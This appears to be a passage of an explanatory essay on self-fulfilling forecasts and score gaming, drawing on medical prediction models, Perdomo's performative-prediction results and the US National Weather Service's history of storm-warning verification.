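| Survival; treat those likely to survive | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Heart attack; treat those at high risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Heart attack; treat those at high risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

Suppose a model correctly predicts that half of a clinic's untreated patients have a 0.3 risk of a heart attack and the rest have a 0.1 risk. The clinic has been treating no one, and now gives the high-risk patients a drug that halves their risk. The model's AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56 and its skill score from 0.06 to −0.10. Someone who looked only at those figures might withdraw the model, even though using it to decide whom to treat had cut the clinic's heart attack rate from 20 to 12.5 per cent.

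Van Amsterdam and colleagues also simulated many combinations of risks and treatment effects. Even without extreme treatment effects, some harmful models had a rising AUC, in some cases by more than 0.1. The simulations used no patient data, so they show that the problem can arise under ordinary conditions but not how often it does.

### Calibration before and after

The paper's result on calibration is stricter. Suppose a model is calibrated on the old records, and doctors then use it to treat one group but not the other. If the same forecasts are still calibrated afterwards, using the model did not change the average outcome in either group, because either both groups get the same treatment as before or the treatment has no average effect in the group where it changed.

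In a 2023 preprint of the paper, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove this by comparing event rates. The two groups have different forecasts, so if the forecasts are calibrated on the old records, each one equals its group's old event rate. If they are also calibrated on the new records, each one equals its group's new rate too, so each group's event rate must be the same in both sets of records.

The theorem doesn't imply that every model with calibrated forecasts is useless. The refitted cancer model is calibrated on the new records but was never calibrated on the old ones, and it keeps a harmful policy in place. A policy with an average effect of zero can also harm some patients. If withholding a treatment helps half of a group and hurts the other half equally, the group's event rate stays the same.

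### Errors that leave no trace

Doctors have long worried about self-fulfilling forecasts for patients in a coma. Mertens, King and colleagues (2021), in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, describe how a forecast of a poor outcome can lead doctors to withdraw life support, after which the patient dies. They are concerned about the effect on medical knowledge as well as the deaths. Suppose that 10 of 100 patients with such a forecast would have recovered with continued treatment. If doctors withdraw treatment from all 100, every forecast comes true, and the records don't show the 10 mistakes.

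*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes forecasts that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. A forecast of death is the second kind if it changes how the patient dies but the patient would have died anyway. Both kinds look the same afterwards, so doctors can't learn from the records which kind they made, even if every forecast was right.

Such errors can also outlast the conditions that produced them. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical model used to decide which patients may use a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body. Patients with less than a 10 per cent chance of survival are excluded. If the machines improve enough to save some of these patients, nobody finds out, because they are never treated with one.

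*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier forecasts influenced, and learning from patients whose treatment continued despite a poor forecast. But those patients may differ from the rest, perhaps because their doctors saw some sign of hope. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer a trial that gives the model to randomly chosen caregivers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. In the radiotherapy example, such a trial would find 40 per cent survival with the model and 50 per cent without it.

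None of this work tests how anyone responds to being scored. The doctors in these examples withhold treatment because they believe the forecast and gain nothing when it comes true. If a developer kept whichever model had the best AUC after deployment, that would create an incentive, because it would favour the harmful cancer model over a harmless one.

### Public forecasts that come true

Economists asked much earlier whether a public forecast could be right if people reacted to it. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) traces the question to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible because publishing them could make them false. In 1954, Herbert Simon used a fixed-point theorem to show that an election forecast can remain correct after voters react to it. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani did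 the same that year for forecasts of social events in general.

When a forecast is a single number and the result changes continuously with it, at least one forecast must match its own result. Let f(p) be the result after a forecaster publishes p, where both lie between 0 and 1. At p = 0 the result can't be below the forecast, and at p = 1 it can't be above it. The gap f(p) − p must therefore equal zero for some p from 0 to 1.

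Suppose a candidate would get 60 per cent of the vote if nobody published a poll, or if the poll showed a tie. Each point above 50 in a published poll lowers the candidate's share by half a point, because some supporters stay at home. If a pollster publishes 60 per cent, the candidate gets 55, but a published figure of 56.7 per cent would match the result. The proof shows that such a figure exists, but not how to find it or whether the pollster would gain by publishing it.

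### Finding calibrated forecasts under any influence

Perdomo proves that a forecaster can find calibrated forecasts efficiently without knowing how people react to them, even if a small change in the forecast can sharply change the reaction. Such jumps are common in practice. In Perdomo's example, school counsellors give extra attention to pupils whose predicted chances fall below a threshold.

The method makes forecasts one at a time and uses past errors to choose the next one.

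1. For each possible forecast, add up the past errors (outcome minus forecast), giving more weight to errors from similar forecasts and similar cases.
2. A positive total means that similar forecasts have been too low, and a negative total means that they have been too high. Choose a forecast for which the total is zero.
3. If no total is zero, forecast 1 if the totals are all positive and 0 if they are all negative.

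The new error can't reinforce the weighted total of similar past errors, whatever the outcome. The total therefore grows only about as fast as the square root of the number of forecasts, and the average error shrinks towards zero. To get a single forecasting rule, the forecaster uses the rule from a randomly chosen past round.

Perdomo measures calibration with a list of tests, each of which weights the errors differently. One test might count only forecasts about older patients. With 100 tests and a million outcomes, the theorem guarantees with 95 per cent confidence that the average weighted error is no more than about 0.02 on every test. The weights must change continuously with the forecast, which matters a great deal when the reaction to the forecast jumps.

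### Calibrated forecasts that explain nothing

In Perdomo's counterexample, the forecaster predicts one kind of event and has no information to distinguish one occasion from another. If the published forecast p is 0.5 or less, the event's probability becomes p + 0.01, and if p is higher, it becomes p − 0.01. Every forecast is wrong by 0.01, so there is no fixed point.

A forecaster who influences the outcome can still pass some tests by choosing at random, with equal chance, between two nearby forecasts such as 0.5 and 0.501. Suppose that forecasting 0.5 makes the probability 0.51, and forecasting 0.501 makes it 0.491. The average forecast and the average probability are then both 0.5005. A test whose weights change smoothly with the forecast gives the two forecasts almost the same weight, so their errors almost cancel. Grouping the forecasts by exact value could reveal the errors, but reliably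 detecting a gap of 0.01 would take about 10,000 outcomes in each group.

These forecasts explain none of the variance in the outcomes. Their expected Brier penalty is 0.25, the same as for forecasting 0.5 on every fair coin flip. Announcing 0 would lower both the probability and the expected penalty to 0.01, and announcing 1 would give the same penalty. Perdomo concludes that calibration is not enough, and that a good forecaster should also steer the outcome.

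By the indifference test, the example supports the opposite conclusion. The forecaster missed no information, because there was none to find. The whole improvement from 0.25 to 0.01 comes from making the event almost certain to happen or almost certain not to, which calibration at least gives the forecaster no reason to do.

A stronger objection is that calibrated forecasts can do harm. Suppose the heart clinic treats high-risk patients only if their forecast is above 0.2. Their risk is 0.15 with treatment and 0.3 without it, so no single forecast is right. (This example is new here.) The forecaster can pass every smooth test only by giving forecasts very close to 0.2, with a randomly chosen third of the patients just below the threshold and the rest just above it. The overall rate of heart attacks is then 0.2, as forecast, but a third of the patients have gone without an effective drug to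 make the forecasts come true on average.

### Warnings and the search for storm reports

Records of severe-weather warnings show what scoring does when forecasters can influence the evidence but not the weather. The US National Weather Service began scoring its local storm warnings in 1979, using reports collected by the same offices that issued the warnings. A warning counted as correct in a county if someone reported a tornado, hail at least three quarters of an inch across, a gust of at least 50 knots or significant wind damage there while the warning was in force.

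The service used two main scores. The probability of detection is the share of reported severe events that had a warning. The false alarm ratio is the share of warned counties with no report. If a severe storm passes over empty farmland and nobody reports it, the warning counts as a false alarm.

Hales (1987), in *An Examination of the National Weather Service Severe Local Storm Warning Program*, compared the four years up to 1979 with the four years after. Reports of severe thunderstorms rose by 86 per cent nationally, or by more than 10,000. They rose by 209 per cent in Ohio and not at all in Mississippi.

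In Missouri, reports rose by 330 per cent in the counties covered by the Columbia office and by 62 per cent in the rest of the state, a difference the weather can't explain. From 1980 the Columbia staff had been phoning police and civil defence agencies after storms, and they had trained more volunteer spotters. In Ohio, where offices also followed up vigorously, reports multiplied while the number of warnings hardly changed.

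It is harder to say how much of the increase was a response to the scores. Reports of wind and hail were already rising in the 1970s, and Columbia also had a new radar and a new manager. Scoring began at every office at once, so there were no unscored offices for comparison.

### Looking only where the warnings were

The Oklahoma City office provides clearer evidence. In 1983 it began searching for reports after storms, but it contacted only the counties it had warned. The numbers of events with and without warnings in this table were calculated from Hales's totals and detection rates.

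| Year | County warnings | Reported events with a warning | Reported events without one | False alarm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 270 | 52 | 64 | 84% |
| 1982 | 563 | 131 | 127 | 80% |
| 1983 | 551 | 364 | 135 | 51% |
| 1984 | 568 | 400 | 109 | 42% |
| 1985 | 543 | 432 | 126 | 35% |

Between 1982 and 1983, the number of reported events with a warning nearly tripled, while the number without one hardly changed. A stormier year should have raised both numbers, and better warnings alone would have moved events from the second group to the first without raising the total. Searching for events only in warned counties would produce this pattern, although Hales also credits better science and technology with part of the improvement.

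The extra reports may all have been genuine, and they made the record more complete. But the search could find only successes, because it didn't cover severe storms that the office had missed. Rewarding calibration wouldn't solve this, because an office that gave storms a 0.7 chance of being severe could search until 70 per cent of them had a report and then stop.

Offices can also improve their scores by not warning places where few people live. Suppose a storm has a 0.6 chance of being severe, and people report 90 per cent of severe storms in a city but 20 per cent in a rural county. A warning then has a 0.54 chance of verifying in the city and a 0.12 chance in the rural county. In the late 1970s, Lincoln County in Colorado had 205 warnings and only four reports of severe weather.

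Some forecasters told Hales that they considered how likely they were to receive a report. Some outlying Missouri counties received less than a quarter as many severe-thunderstorm warnings as urban ones, a difference too large for the climate to explain. Brier worried about this kind of "playing the system," which may leave rural people without a warning. Hales thought that searching for reports could encourage offices to warn remote counties.

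As a remedy, Hales proposed a separate detection score for the most serious events, such as strong tornadoes, hail at least two inches across and storms that killed someone. These made up about 12 per cent of reported events between 1982 and 1985, and were more likely than other events to be recorded whether or not anyone searched for them. In 1984 the Denver and Jackson offices had only fair scores for all events but issued warnings for every serious one. Both offices said they issued warnings whenever a storm met their criteria, with little concern for verification.

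### Who records the time of the hail

A decade later, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *NWS's Verification System for Severe and Hazardous Weather Forecasting Needs Modernization* (1998) looked at how offices compiled their records. Within a day of a storm, staff made extra calls to counties that had a warning but no report. Some asked whether the hail was dime-sized, roughly the minimum needed to verify a warning. Some offices also seemed to enter gusts of exactly 50 knots when they knew only that the wind had caused damage.

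Changing the recorded time of an event could also improve a score. If hail fell at 4:10 and the office issued its warning at 4:14, recording the hail a few minutes later would turn a miss into a success. Many staff said they knew of other offices that did this. The inspectors believed that some such changes occurred, but found no evidence of anyone intentionally altering data to improve scores. They compared logged reports with the final records at four offices, and most of the reports matched. That check couldn't detect changes made before logging, when forecasters often wrote times on scraps of paper that they later threw away.

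The inspectors also surveyed all 115 offices and received 105 replies. In 33 offices, forecasters verified their own warnings no more than 10 per cent of the time, but in nine offices they did so at least 41 per cent of the time. The survey shows that forecasters could have favoured themselves, and the interviews suggest that some did. Neither shows how much this changed the scores.

The inspectors judged the scores mostly valid and concluded that new radars had improved the forecasts. The probability of detection rose from 65 per cent in 1990 to 82 per cent in 1996. But more than half of the offices had also taken steps to recruit more spotters, so the rise doesn't measure the radars' contribution alone. The inspectors recommended recording the source of every report and having a third party check warnings that the same forecaster had issued and verified. The Weather Service agreed to most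 of their recommendations, but opposed adding to the database the name of the person who collected each report.

In 2007 the National Weather Service replaced county warnings with warnings for smaller areas drawn around each storm. Wolf and Christensen note in *On the Precision of Threats in National Weather Service Severe Weather Warnings* that the agency's leaders use the scores for these warnings to track its performance. The scores still depended on people reporting what they saw. According to the North Dakota Department of Water Resources' *Verified Weather Warnings* (2014), 9,908 of the 18,550 severe thunderstorm and tornado warnings issued in the previous year verified, and some of the others were for severe storms that nobody reported.

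NSSL, the US government's severe-storms laboratory, explains that the number of reports can also change the score for a successful warning. Seven reports from the same warning can add seven hits to an office's statistics, while a single report adds one. Reports also affect the measured lead time, the interval between the warning and the severe weather. NSSL says the first report rarely marks the moment a storm became severe, so the measured lead time is usually longer than the real one.
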